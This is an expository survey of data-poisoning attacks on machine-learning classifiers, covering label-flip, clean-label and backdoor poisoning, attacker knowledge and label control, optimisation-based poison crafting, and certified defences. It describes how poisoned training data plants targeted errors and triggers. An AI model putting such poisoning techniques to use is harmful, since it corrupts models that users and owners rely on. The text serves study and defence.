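# Error-specific data poisoning: control of labels and transfer to unknown models

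## Poisoning attacks, labels and the kinds of error an attacker can seek

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. The attacker adds data to the training set, or alters data already there, so that a model trained on it misbehaves for as long as people use it. In an evasion attack, by contrast, the attacker leaves training alone and disguises the inputs to a finished model.

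*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) is a taxonomy that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes as a common vocabulary for the field. It dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, when researchers misled software that writes signatures for detecting computer worms. An attack on spam filters followed in 2008. The attacker sends spam padded with long runs of words from ordinary mail. These messages enter the training set labelled as spam, so the filter learns to treat ordinary words as a sign of spam and starts filtering out legitimate email.

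The spam attacker only needs to make the filter a nuisance. Other attackers want a specific error, such as a face-recognition lock mistaking one particular stranger for one particular employee. An attack is error-specific if the attacker wants the model to put an input into one chosen wrong class, and error-generic if any wrong class will do. How much an error-specific attacker can achieve depends heavily on whether they can choose the labels of the training examples and how much they know about the model that will learn from those examples.

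### Classifiers, boundaries and labellers

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, write the training set as N pairs (x_i, y_i), where x_i is an input, such as a photograph, and y_i is its label, such as a person's name. Training uses these pairs to produce a function f_θ that assigns a label to any new input. Here f is the model's design, or architecture, and θ is its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Training adjusts θ to make the loss small, where the loss measures how far the model's answers depart from the labels. Ordinary training cannot check whether a label is right, so a wrong label affects θ in the same way as a correct one.

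We can picture the inputs as points on a sheet of paper, coloured by label. The trained classifier divides the sheet into regions, one for each class, and the line between two regions is the decision boundary. *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of the field by Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), uses the example of road signs, with stop signs on one side of the line and speed limits on the other. A few poisoned points can tilt the whole line until many stop signs fall on the speed-limit side. Placed differently, they can dent the line around a single stop sign and leave the rest roughly where it was.

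For a modern neural network, the points on the sheet are best thought of as feature representations rather than raw pixels. A feature representation is the set of numbers the model computes from an input before classifying it. Two pictures that look nothing alike to a person can be close together on the sheet, which matters a lot for some of the attacks.

Labels may come from a person, a crowd of paid online workers, an antivirus service or another model. Vassilev and colleagues give malware detection as an example of labelling that the attacker does not control. Anyone can submit a program to a threat-intelligence platform, but antivirus signatures or another external method then determine whether it is labelled malicious or harmless in the training set. The submitter therefore chooses only the input. An attacker who can also choose the labels of poisoned examples has label control.

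### What the attacker changes

Cinà and colleagues describe a poisoned example as a pair (x_i + δ_i, y′_i), where δ_i is whatever the attacker adds to the original input x_i, and y′_i is the label the example ends up with. The main kinds of poison drop out of this notation:

- If δ_i is zero and y′_i differs from the true label y_i, the attacker has changed labels and left the inputs alone. This is a label-flip attack.
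- If δ_i is not zero and y′_i equals y_i, the attacker has altered the input and the label is still correct. This is a clean-label attack.
- If the attacker changes both, people often speak of a dirty-label attack, a term that also covers label flips.

*Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2026) sorts attackers the same way for regression, where the model predicts a quantity and the label is a number.

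Clean-label poisoning is defined in two ways. *SAGE* (2026) defines it by the data, as an attack that perturbs the features and leaves the original labels intact. Vassilev and colleagues define it by the attacker's powers, as poisoning by someone who does not control the labels. The two definitions mostly cover the same attacks, but they can disagree. An attacker with full control of the labels might still keep them correct so that the poisoned examples pass inspection, and an attacker with no control of the labels might submit an ambiguous picture that the labeller mislabels. The most useful test is whether the poisoned example's label in the training set is the one an honest labeller would give it. *GShield* (2025) classes clean-label attacks as a type of label flipping, which is a contradiction on either definition because a clean-label attack flips no labels.

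A backdoor attack makes the model err only when an input contains a chosen pattern, the trigger. In Chen and colleagues' example, the trigger is a particular pair of reading glasses. The face-recognition system identifies anyone wearing that pair as a person the attacker has chosen, while a different pair has no effect. They define the attacker by a target label y^t, a key k (the glasses) and a function Σ that generates from the key all the inputs that should open the backdoor. The attack succeeds to the extent that the probability of f_θ(x^b) = y^t is high, say above 90%, for inputs x^b in Σ(k). The model should stay accurate on all other inputs. The attacker has to poison the training data and later show the trigger to the trained model. Vassilev and colleagues note that no other attack in the literature needs control of both training and test data.

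Backdoor attacks may or may not change labels. BadNets, one of the first backdoor attacks (2017), added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels to the class the attacker wanted. Researchers later built clean-label backdoors, which typically need more poisoned examples, according to NIST. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lists a method called FLIP that plants a backdoor by changing only labels, so an attack can be both a label-flip and a backdoor attack.

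Flipped labels work well for an attack on a single input, and Vassilev and colleagues treat this as the obvious method for any attacker who can flip labels. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) reports that researchers generally use label flipping to study broad loss of accuracy and backdoors to study attacks on chosen inputs, but this division is a habit of experimental design.

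### What the attacker knows

The victim model is the model trained on the poisoned data. Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, list four things an attacker might know about it: the training data, the features it uses, the learning algorithm (including the objective it minimises), and the trained parameters. A white-box attacker knows all four. Real attackers rarely know this much, but people test defences against white-box attackers to see how much damage an attack could do in the worst case.

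"Black-box" is a looser term. Vassilev and colleagues reserve it for attackers with minimal or no knowledge, and call everything between that and full knowledge gray-box. Cinà and colleagues also apply it to attackers with partial knowledge of the data or the model. The wider sense is more useful for poisoning. In this sense, a black-box attacker lacks knowledge of the victim's parameters, design or training data, and one must then ask which of these is missing.

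Biggio and Roli (2017) argue in *Wild Patterns* that no attacker is completely ignorant of the target system. The attacker knows what task the system performs, and hence roughly what data it learned from, and must also have some idea of the features. For example, adding code that never executes does not change the output of a malware detector that monitors what programs do while they run, so an attacker who doesn't know whether the detector examines behaviour or code can waste the whole effort.

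An attacker who lacks full knowledge of the victim's system usually trains a surrogate, a stand-in model that the attacker knows completely. The attacker designs poison that works on the surrogate and plants it in the victim's data. The poison transfers if it also works on the victim's model. Muñoz-González and colleagues distinguish two cases: an attacker who knows the learning algorithm but not the training data collects similar data, while one who knows the data but not the algorithm substitutes another algorithm. Cinà and colleagues found that most black-box poisoning relies on surrogates and transfer. The alternative is to query the victim repeatedly and use its answers to refine the attack. Cinà and colleagues also include the test input among the things that are useful for an attacker to know, since poison tuned to one photograph of a stop sign may not work on another photograph of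 the same sign.

Knowledge of the victim's system and control of labels can partly substitute for each other. In Chen and colleagues' study, the attacker knew neither the model nor its training data but could label every poisoned photograph with the desired name. Around 50 such photographs, in a training set of about 600,000, were enough to create a backdoor that worked more than 90% of the time. An attacker who must use correct labels can mislead the model only through the features. Cinà and colleagues report that one prominent family of clean-label attacks becomes impractical when the attacker does not know exactly how the victim computes those features.

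### Three separate questions about the goal

Muñoz-González and colleagues describe the attacker's goal by three characteristics, each of which answers a different question.

How does the harm relate to the system's normal work? An integrity attack causes the errors the attacker wants while the model otherwise works normally. An availability attack degrades the model until legitimate users cannot rely on it. (The framework also has privacy violations, where the attacker extracts information, but Cinà and colleagues knew of no poisoning attack with that aim.)

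An attacker can seek errors on particular inputs, such as those of one user or one protected service (a targeted attack), or on inputs in general (an indiscriminate attack).

The 2017 paper introduced error specificity, which describes whether an attacker wants a particular wrong answer from the model. The framework it built on dealt with two-class problems, such as spam and not spam, where only one wrong answer is possible. The paper aimed to poison classifiers with many classes, where "misclassified" is ambiguous because a handwritten 8, for example, can be mistaken for any of nine other digits. An attack is specific if the attacker wants the sample put into a particular class, and generic if any class except the true one will do. Formally, the error-specific attacker chooses the desired wrong answers and looks for poison that brings the model's answers close to them.

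The last two questions are easy to confuse, so here is a toy classifier that knows stop signs, yield signs and speed limits:

| | One chosen wrong class (error-specific) | Any wrong class (error-generic) |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen inputs (targeted) | The stop sign at one crossing reads as a speed limit | The stop sign at one crossing reads as anything except a stop sign |
| Inputs in general (indiscriminate) | Signs of every kind read as speed limits | Signs of every kind read as something they are not |

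The table omits integrity and availability because they depend on how much of the system still works after the attack. The attacks in the top row look like integrity attacks, since a car that misjudges one crossing drives normally elsewhere. If the attacker targets all stop signs instead of one, the attack is still aimed at a chosen set of inputs, but the classifier becomes useless. Muñoz-González and colleagues therefore allow an error-specific attack to violate either integrity or availability, whether it is targeted or indiscriminate.

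With two classes, the columns of the table merge, because a detector that gets a malicious program wrong can only have called it harmless. The attacker can still care about the direction of the error. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) points out that defenders of a malware detector may worry only about malicious programs that pass as benign, and not about benign ones that raise an alarm. But in the 2017 scheme, this preference is a choice of which inputs are misclassified. An attacker who wants malware to pass as harmless chooses malicious programs as the inputs, and that choice determines the wrong answer. This is why Muñoz-González and colleagues consider error-specific attacks plausible only for problems with more than two classes.

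The distinction takes a different form in regression, which has no classes. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues call an attack error-specific if the attacker wants a certain type of error, such as predictions that are too high, and error-generic if any inaccuracy will do.

### How the distinctions get merged

Much of the literature draws fewer than three distinctions. Cinà et al. define all three but then classify indiscriminate poisoning as an availability attack and targeted poisoning as an integrity attack. Carnerero-Cano et al. and Zhao et al. both treat "indiscriminate" and "availability" as synonyms, and likewise "targeted" and "integrity". *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) describes targeted attacks as ones that do not significantly lower overall performance, so its use of "targeted" already implies an integrity attack.

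Attacks that make a model useless usually harm all inputs, and attacks that harm only a few inputs usually leave the model working. This is true of most published attacks, but it doesn't work as a definition, because an availability attack can be limited to some users. *A Survey on Adversarial Machine Learning for Code Data* (2024) describes availability attacks on code-completion models in which the victims may be all users or only a certain group. The trigger can be a pattern that occurs naturally in one company's work, such as information identifying the company, and the model then suggests unusable, insecure code to that company's programmers. The service has failed for them, while users elsewhere may see nothing wrong.

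*Beyond Full Poisoning* (2024) divides attacks differently, using "availability" and "indiscriminate" for two separate kinds. Both lower the model's overall accuracy, but in this paper an availability attack perturbs all or nearly all of the training set. A reader who took "availability" in the 2017 sense would misread the comparison.

The most confusing term is "targeted". In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, a paper on evasion, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) use "targeted misclassification" for forcing the output into a specific class, which is error specificity. Muñoz-González and colleagues decline in a footnote to follow this usage, because earlier work on attacks had already used "targeted" for the choice of inputs, and Biggio and Roli have a nearly identical footnote. Usage has remained inconsistent. In the same year, Chen and colleagues call their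 attack targeted because the backdoor leads to a label the attacker has specified and because the model otherwise performs normally. In *SAGE*, nine years later, a targeted attack is one that makes the model misclassify specific test instances.

The confusion often does no harm, since the attacker chooses both the input and the wrong answer in nearly all the targeted and backdoor attacks in Cinà and colleagues' survey. It matters when someone asks what an attacker needs, because making a model misclassify one photograph of a dog is easier than making it classify that photograph as a fish. Evidence that an attacker can cause some error does not show that they can cause a particular one.

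### Three cases that strain the terms

In one experiment, Muñoz-González and colleagues poisoned a classifier of handwritten digits so that it would misread 8s as 3s. The attack is error-specific because the wrong answer is fixed, and targeted because the inputs are fixed too. They call it an availability attack because their attacker has no preference about the other digits. The attacker's list of desired answers contains only 8s labelled as 3s. To turn this into an integrity attack, the attacker would add the other digits to the list with their correct labels. Most of the harm did stay with the 8s, so someone who judged by outcome could defend calling it an integrity attack. "Availability" still seems right for a machine that sorts letters by postcode, since it would be broken if it could not read an 8.

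The term "particular inputs" can cover very different amounts of data. The target in this experiment is a whole class, a tenth of everything the model might see, while in Cinà and colleagues' illustration of a targeted attack it is one stop sign. NIST's taxonomy refers to a small number of targeted samples, but it also classifies work on attacking entire subpopulations of the data as targeted poisoning.

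Class-oriented poisoning fits the existing terms even less well. *Towards Class-Oriented Poisoning Attacks Against Neural Networks* (Zhao and Lao, 2022) describes two attacks that degrade a model in a chosen way. In one, the model assigns all or most inputs to a single "supplanter" class. For example, a military image classifier might label almost everything as a missile, including birds and planes, and so cause panic or trigger a defence system. In the other, the model fails to recognise a single "victim" class, such as missiles, but stays accurate on the rest.

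Zhao and Lao call the supplanter attack "error-generic" and the victim attack "error-specific". Under the 2017 definitions, these labels are nearly reversed. In the supplanter attack, the attacker chooses one wrong answer and tries to make the model give it for all inputs, so the attack is error-specific and indiscriminate. In the victim attack, the attacker chooses the inputs and only needs the model to get them wrong, so the attack is targeted and error-generic. Because the victim attack also aims to keep the other classes accurate, it is close to an integrity attack, although Zhao and Lao present both attacks as availability attacks.

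Their supplanter attack relies on label control. The attacker takes an image from another class, strengthens the features typical of its true class, weakens those of the supplanter class, and labels the result as the supplanter. Fitting this example should force the model to stretch the supplanter's region a long way. Zhao and Lao measure success by the share of images that the poisoning moves into the supplanter class. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, this share reached 85.6%, and the model's accuracy fell from 74.87% to 6.73%. These figures come from a severe test in which an already trained model continued its training on a single poisoned image and nothing else. They show how far a model can be pushed in a chosen direction, but they are little guide to the effect on a victim who mixes the poison with plenty of clean data. Plain label flipping did far less under the same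 kind of treatment. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, it moved only about 0.5% of images into the supplanter class after 50 passes, compared with roughly 60% for the crafted image after 20. Their method needed control of the label, but much of its effect came from the choice of input.

An attack that makes a face-recognition lock mistake one person for another must be error-specific, because the door opens only if the lock identifies the intruder as an employee with access. (For a fugitive avoiding a watchlist, any wrong name will do.) The attack is also clearly an integrity attack, because a lock that failed for everyone would soon be replaced. Whether it is targeted depends on the version. Chen and colleagues built one backdoor around a single face, which fits the definition well. The version with the glasses works for different people who put them on, so the attacker has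 chosen a pattern rather than a person. Cinà and colleagues still count such backdoors as targeted because only inputs with the trigger are affected.

### Label control in NIST's taxonomy

NIST's 2025 taxonomy lists six capabilities that an attacker of a predictive model might have. Five are powers, such as control of training data or the ability to query the model. The other, "label limit", is a restriction, although the glossary defines it as a capability with which an attacker "does not control the labels of training samples in supervised learning". The taxonomy uses it to separate clean-label poisoning, where the attacker does not control the labels, from what it calls regular poisoning, where the attacker does.

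In this vocabulary, label control is the default, and attacks without it are called clean-label. Muñoz-González and colleagues instead say that the attacker typically does not control the labels and has to shape the poisoned inputs so that they receive the desired ones. Vassilev and colleagues describe the clean-label attacker as a realistic threat model for supervised learning, with malware labelling as the example, and do not claim that label control is the usual case in practice.

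According to the taxonomy, research on targeted poisoning mostly assumes that the attacker has no control over labels, because the attack is so easy otherwise. An attacker who controls the labels can simply insert several examples with the desired label, and the model will learn the wrong answer. This explanation assumes an error-specific attack, since it refers to a desired label, but the taxonomy doesn't make error specificity a separate category. Its glossary has entries for label flipping, label limit and targeted poisoning, but not for error specificity.

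## The argument that choosing the error requires choosing the labels

An attacker who can choose the training labels can easily cause a chosen error, and early attacks suggested that this control was necessary. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues, 2018) reviewed three targeted attacks and concluded that they "require control of the labeling process". The attacks were against a spam filter, a classifier of patients' health data and, in Chen and colleagues' backdoor attack, a face-recognition system. Suciu and colleagues objected that real attackers, such as malware writers, often lack this control.

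Three attacks that used label control do not prove that every attack needs it. That takes an argument.

### Three premises

Call the target's true class A and the class the attacker wants B.

1. To make A-like inputs read as B, the attacker must give the model B-labelled examples in the region where A-like inputs lie.
2. An honest labeller calls examples in that region A.
3. The labeller and the model judge likeness in the same way, so "that region" is the same place for both.

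The attacker must therefore control the labels. Suciu and colleagues note that the more closely a poison sample resembles the target, the more it moves the decision boundary, but also the more likely the labeller is to give it the target's label instead of the one the attacker wants.

The argument depends most on premise 3. Premise 1 is about a region of the model's feature representations, premise 2 is about a region of pictures or programs as the labeller perceives them, and only premise 3 makes these the same region. If premise 3 is false, the model can represent an example among the As even though it looks like a B to the labeller, as happens in clean-label attacks on neural networks. The spam attack on Suciu and colleagues' list arguably already worked this way. The spammer writes spam that resembles a particular legitimate email, so that the filter will later block that email. The spam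 is correctly labelled "spam". The spammer has to foresee this label but doesn't have to choose it, because the labeller can judge the message by its source, while the filter classifies it by its words.

Premise 2 fails when the labeller is careless, cannot tell the classes apart, or takes the attacker's word for the label.

Premise 1 is a claim about how models generalise, and it is false for some models. *Robust learning under clean-label attack* (Blum, Hanneke and colleagues, 2021) gives an extreme case. A learner has to find which interval between 0 and 1 is positive, when in fact every point is negative. It returns the longest interval that contains no negative example. An attacker who wants some point x classified as positive adds correctly labelled negative examples everywhere else, until the interval around x is the longest one left. The model then classifies x as positive without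 having seen any positive examples. This learner is badly designed, and one that returns the shortest interval consistent with the data is nearly immune, so whether premise 1 holds depends on the learner.

### A worked example on a line

In a simple example, a classifier sorts numbers between 0 and 10 into two classes, A and B. The clean training set has 100 A examples at 0 and 100 B examples at 10. The model averages each class and puts the boundary midway between the two averages, at 5, so it classifies an input at 4 as A. The attacker can add examples but cannot remove any.

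To get the input at 4 classified as B, the attacker has to push the boundary below 4. The A average is already 0, as low as it can go, so the B average must fall from 10 to below 8. If the attacker can choose labels freely, the best poison is an example at 0 labelled B. After k of these, the B average is 1000/(100 + k), which drops below 8 once k passes 25, so the attacker needs 26 poisons.

Now suppose an honest labeller assigns the labels, calling everything from 5 upwards B and everything below 5 A. An example at 0 would be labelled A and have no effect. The lowest position labelled B is 5, and k poisons there bring the B average to (1000 + 5k)/(100 + k), which first falls below 8 at k = 67.

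For an input at 2 to be classified as B, the B average has to fall below 4. An attacker who can choose labels freely can achieve this with 151 poisons. An attacker restricted to honest labels cannot, because every B example lies at 5 or above, so their average must too. The boundary therefore stays above 2.5 no matter how many poisons the attacker adds.

| Input the attacker wants read as B | Poisons needed with free labels | Poisons needed with honest labels |
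|---|---|---|
| 4 | 26 | 67 |
| 3 | 67 | 401 |
| 2 | 151 | No number is enough |

If the labels must be honest, the attacker needs more poisons to cause the error, and further into A's side of the true line cannot cause it at all. The example also shows that premise 1 is too strong as stated. The 67 honest poisons all lie at 5, on B's side of the line, yet they change the model's prediction at 4, where there are no examples of either class. This happens because the model averages over all its training examples, so an example in one place affects its predictions in another.

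The number of poison examples needed to cause each error depends on the learner. Suppose the model instead put the boundary midway between the closest pair of opposing examples. A single correctly labelled poison example at 5 would then move the boundary to 2.5, and the model would misclassify the inputs at 3 and 4. Correctly labelled poison still couldn't cause an error at 2, but one example at 3 falsely labelled B could, because it would move the boundary to 1.5.

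How far does this protection extend beyond toy examples? Blum and colleagues studied an attacker who may add any number of examples, provided all of them have correct labels. On a line with a single cut-off, the protection is good. A learner that fits all its training data must put the cut-off somewhere between the last A and the first B, and correctly labelled poison can only narrow that gap. If natural examples are plentiful, few inputs fall inside the gap to begin with. (In the toy example the gap runs all the way from 0 to 10, which is why the input at 4 was so exposed.)

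In two or more dimensions, the protection can disappear. Blum and colleagues prove that if examples may lie arbitrarily close to the true boundary, no method of learning a linear classifier can guarantee that only a small share of inputs is open to attack, however much clean data it has. An empty margin around the boundary makes a guarantee possible, but the clean data required grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The support vector machine (SVM), a standard method that chooses the boundary with the widest margin, has this exponential requirement even when the margin is large and the attacker may add only one example.

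In these proofs, the labeller and the model see the same features, so premise 3 holds. The argument still fails, this time because premise 1 is false. However, the proofs assume an attacker who knows the full training set, the target and the correct rule.

### The attack as a two-level optimisation problem

The experimental tradition went about things differently and treated poisoning as a problem for an optimiser. In 2017 Muñoz-González and colleagues wrote down error-generic and error-specific attacks in one framework. Let T be the clean training data, P the poison, and V a set of validation examples that the attacker holds back to measure the damage. Training on T and P together gives parameters θ̂. In slightly simplified notation:

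- Inner problem, for both attacks: θ̂ is the θ that minimises the training objective J(T ∪ P, θ).
- Outer problem, error-generic: choose P to maximise the loss L(V, θ̂).
- Outer problem, error-specific: choose P to minimise the loss L(V′, θ̂).

V′ contains the same inputs as V, but the attacker has replaced the labels with the answers they want the model to give. The first attacker pushes the model away from the true labels, while the second pulls it towards the labels in V′.

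The problem has two levels because the attacker controls P and cares about θ̂, and the only link between them is the victim's training run. To see whether moving a poisoned example helps, the attacker has to work out how the trained model would change in response. Muñoz-González and colleagues handle one poisoned example at a time:

1. Start from an input x_c with a label y_c.
2. Train the model on the clean data plus this example.
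3. Compute how a small change in x_c would change the trained parameters, and through them the outer loss.
4. Move x_c a small step in the direction that helps the attacker, and undo any part of the step that breaks the limits on what x_c may be.
5. Repeat until the gains become negligible.

Step 3 takes the most computation. Earlier attacks solved a system of equations whose computing time grows with the cube of the number of parameters and whose memory use grows with the square. For the network of about 450,000 parameters attacked in the 2017 paper, that would mean a matrix with some 200 billion entries. The paper introduced a less demanding method called back-gradient optimisation, which runs training for a limited number of steps and then retraces them in reverse, recomputing the earlier parameters instead of storing them.

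Muñoz-González and colleagues assume that the attacker chooses the label y_c in step 1, and the procedure then keeps it fixed while x_c changes. But in the same paper, they say that attackers typically do not control labels.

The two statements are compatible in principle. The limits in step 4 may depend on y_c, and the paper mentions using them to make sure that the poisoned example receives the label the attacker wants. The formula could therefore account for an honest labeller, but this would require a mathematical description of how the labeller would judge every image the optimiser might produce. Such a description is hard to write for a human labeller.

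### Turning 8s into 3s

The paper's main error-specific experiment, the attack on 8s, used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The victim was a multiclass logistic classifier, a linear model, trained on 1,000 images. V′ was the attacker's list of 8s labelled as 3s. The researchers added up to 40 poisoned images, each made by copying a training image of a 3 or an 8, switching its label to the other digit, and then altering its pixels with the optimiser. They repeated the experiment on ten random splits of the data, with 4,000 images for validation and 5,000 for testing.

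When poison made up less than 4% of the training set, the error rate on 8s rose from about 20% to about 50%, and most of the new errors were 8s misclassified as 3s. The error rate on 3s also rose slightly. The starting error rate of 20% is high for this task, presumably because the training set was small and the model was simple. A better classifier might have been harder to poison.

At the start, the attack clearly depended on false labels, since an honest labeller would call a copied 8 an 8. The optimiser might in principle have turned that 8 into something a person would accept as a 3, and the changes it made to the images for the logistic classifier were at least visible. But the same paper also poisoned a convolutional neural network with digits that were visually indistinguishable from the originals, so anyone checking those images would have restored the true labels.

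Controlling the labels doesn't guarantee that an attack succeeds. Ten poisoned images in a training set of 1,000, limited to the digits 1, 5 and 6, did not significantly raise the neural network's error. Under the same conditions, poisoning raised the logistic classifier's error from 2% to 4.3%, while random label flips raised it only to 2.1%.

### Why researchers gave the attacker the labels

One reason to fix the labels was to keep the problem tractable. An optimiser can change a pixel slightly and measure the effect, but it cannot change a label gradually from "3" to "8". Choosing labels means trying combinations, and 40 poisons with ten possible labels each allow 10^40 of them. Muñoz-González and colleagues say they fix the label to reduce the complexity of the problem.

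Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, faced a milder form of the same difficulty. They proved that an attacker can concentrate all the poison for a two-class SVM on two distinct points without weakening the attack. Two of their three attacks then had to search over the proportion of poison in each class, which is quick with two classes. With k classes the attacker may need k(k − 1) distinct points, or 90 for the ten digits, and the search becomes impractical. Their third attack avoids this search by building the poison one example at a time and trying every possible label at each step. All of this assumes that the attacker can give a poisoned example any label.

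The second reason was the habit of testing against the worst case. Koh and colleagues give their attacker the clean training data, the test set and the defender's training procedure. They acknowledge that a real attacker might have less, but they follow the principle of security by design, under which a defender should withstand even an attacker who has all of this. Label control is a natural addition to these advantages. Their setting also leaves little room for an honest labeller, since they consider datasets too large for people to inspect, where automatic filters are the only defence. They state that their attacks are not clean-label and that a human expert might disagree with the labels.

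Such tests help to judge defences but are much less useful for working out what an attacker needs. If an attack succeeds when the attacker has access to the labels, training data and model, its success does not show which of these were necessary.

A third reason is that some attackers do write labels. Muñoz-González and colleagues point to PDFRate, an online service that checks PDF files for malware and lets users confirm or dispute the verdict. A malicious user can submit wrong feedback and gradually corrupt a model that learns from it. They add that reliable labels are scarce in malware detection, and that services such as VirusTotal often contain labelling errors.

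### Error-generic attacks flipped labels too

Published attacks have used false labels even when any error would do. The three-premise argument doesn't explain this, because it gives only attackers who want a specific error a reason to need false labels. In their error-generic experiments on spam and ransomware, Muñoz-González and colleagues started from copies of training examples with the labels flipped. With 15% of the training data poisoned, the error of two linear spam filters rose to as much as 30%. On the digits, they gave the copies random wrong labels, and the overall error almost doubled with less than 6% poison.

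Koh and colleagues used flipped labels even to plan an attack. They first created a bad model to use as a target by training on the clean data plus test examples with flipped labels. They then searched for poison that would make the victim's training produce a similar model.

The explanation is partly historical, since this line of work began with two-class problems, where the only way to mislabel an example is to flip its label. A deeper reason comes from Blum and colleagues, who show that correctly labelled poison can hardly raise a model's overall error. This result assumes that some rule the model can learn classifies everything correctly, and that training always finds a rule that fits all the data. The learned rule must then fit the m clean examples, whatever the attacker has added, and a rule that fits many random examples is right about most new ones. The error stays below roughly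 d/m, up to logarithmic factors, where d measures how flexible the set of learnable rules is. The attacker can influence which nearly correct rule the model learns, and so where its few mistakes fall, but cannot cause many mistakes. False labels remove this protection, because then no correct rule fits all the data.

An attacker who wants errors on all inputs therefore needs false labels more than one who wants a single chosen error. This need depends on how many inputs the attacker wants to affect, a factor missing from the argument at the start of this section.

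One condition of the theorem that matters in practice is that the attacker can only add examples. Cinà and colleagues describe two attacks that damage a neural network's overall accuracy while keeping every label correct. Both alter a large share of the existing training images, leaving few clean examples to counteract the altered ones. Cinà and colleagues consider this a very demanding requirement because training data often comes from many independent contributors.

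False labels alone make a fairly weak attack. Koh and colleagues tested an attack that takes examples from the test set, flips their labels and adds them to the training data. It was much weaker than attacks that also choose the inputs, which raised a spam classifier's error from 3% to 24% with 3% poisoned data, despite defenses designed to remove suspicious examples. They concluded that an attacker facing such defenses probably needs to control the inputs to do a lot of damage with little poisoned data.

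### How many labels have to change

When an attacker can change only labels, the natural measure of a model's resistance is the number of label changes needed to alter its prediction on one input. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) studies this measure for linear classifiers with two classes. The attacker knows that the victim will train a linear classifier but doesn't know the training method or the resulting parameters. One example is a loan applicant who wants the bank's model to approve the application.

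Robustness here is the smallest number of training labels an attacker must change so that some linear classifier fits the whole altered training set and gives the attacker's answer on the target. This equals the fewest mistakes that any linear classifier giving the attacker's answer on the target makes on the clean training data.

Computing this number exactly is NP-complete, which means that no known method does it efficiently on every dataset. The proof shows that a fast method would also solve a well-known hard problem, which is to choose the fewest junctions in a network so that every link has a chosen junction on at least one end. Gupta and colleagues turn each junction and each link into a training example, arranged so that the smallest set of label changes corresponds to the smallest such set of junctions.

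They therefore compute a lower and an upper bound on the number. For the lower bound, they split the training data into small parts, solve each part exactly and add up the results. For the upper bound, they add enough copies of the target, with the attacker's label, to outnumber the original training examples, train a classifier on the combined data, and count the original examples it misclassifies.

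In the most striking case, changing two training labels makes a linear classifier classify a handwritten 0 as a 4. Both relabelled images are plainly zeros, so an honest labeller would have prevented the error. Across 15 datasets, the average upper bound on the label changes needed ranged from about 1% of the training labels for handwritten digits to about 31% for a set of loan records. For a large set of census records, it was about 3%, or some 2,500 of 80,000 labels.

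Changing as few labels as the low figures suggest does not make an attack reliable. The changes ensure only that some linear classifier fits the altered labels and misclassifies the target, and the victim's training may produce a different classifier. Gupta and colleagues tested this by changing the labels and retraining. The retrained model gave the attacker's intended answer about 17% of the time on the digits, where the average count was only about 11 labels, and about 33% of the time on the census records. The attack almost always worked on two versions of a set of tweets, but there the count exceeded a fifth of all the labels. The lower bounds are also inconclusive, since they are zero for many inputs. On the census data the median lower bound was zero, although for 5% of inputs the method could guarantee that more than 500 labels would have to change.

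A different approach is to fix the training method and study the model it produces. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) does this for neural networks, using the fact that an infinitely wide network behaves like a much simpler model whose training can be analysed exactly. An earlier exact method could handle only a few hundred training examples. The new method runs in polynomial time, so the computation grows at a manageable rate with the data, and it can handle common image datasets such as CIFAR-10. Its results are exact only for infinitely wide networks, and the paper uses a looser method for networks of ordinary width.

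For each wrong class c, the calculation finds the smallest number of label changes that would make the model answer c. The lowest of these numbers is the minimum needed to cause any error. An error-specific attacker who can only change labels therefore needs at least as many changes as an error-generic one, and needs more unless their target class is the one that requires the fewest.

Mohgaonkar and colleagues use these counts to improve a known defence, which splits the training data into parts, trains a model on each and takes a majority vote. Each label is in only one part, so changing it can affect only one vote. Earlier guarantees were based on the worst case, in which a single changed label always changes a vote. Under that assumption, ten models in complete agreement can guarantee their joint answer against at most five label changes, and the usual remedy was to train hundreds of models.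 In practice, changing a vote often takes many more label changes. By counting them, Mohgaonkar and colleagues could certify the median CIFAR-10 test image against up to 26.5% more label changes with 10 parts than the older method could with 1,000.

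## What human and crowdsourced labelling prevents

An attacker who needs false labels in a training set has to get them past whoever does the labelling. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2023) suggests that the owner of a dataset cryptographically sign every pair of input and label. If anyone later changes the input or the label, the signature no longer matches. The attacker can still alter inputs before they reach the labellers, get hired as a labeller, or do both. Either way, the attacker can only tamper with new data, so the owner can go back to an older version of the dataset.

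An attacker who supplies inputs has to predict how other people will label them. A malicious worker chooses a label directly, but usually can't choose the input and is only one of several people labelling it.

### Supplying inputs for others to label

The more a poisoned example resembles its target, the stronger its effect, but the more likely people are to give it the target's true label instead of the one the attacker needs. An attacker who wants a particular dog classified as a cat therefore has to use images that people still label as cats, and needs more of them because each has a weaker effect.

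Suciu and colleagues designed an attack called StingRay around this trade-off. It starts with existing examples that have the desired label and lie close to the target in the model's feature representation, then changes each one slightly to make it more like the target. *A Survey on Poisoning Attacks Against Supervised Machine Learning* (Qiu, 2022) describes a cruder method that blends a faint copy of the target into the poisoned images. This doesn't require label control either, but a stronger blend is easier for a person to notice.

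To limit how far an attacker could change an image before people labelled it differently, Suciu and colleagues discarded any poisoned image whose change exceeded 0.14. They took this limit from a user study in the evasion paper by Papernot and colleagues, which found that people label an image correctly as long as no more than 14% of its pixels have changed. But the 14% is the share of pixels changed, while the 0.14 is the largest change to any single pixel. An image with every pixel shifted by 10% would pass their check, although it is far outside the user study's limit. They also report keeping the changes below 3.5%, which probably wouldn't affect how a person labels the image, but the user study can't establish that.

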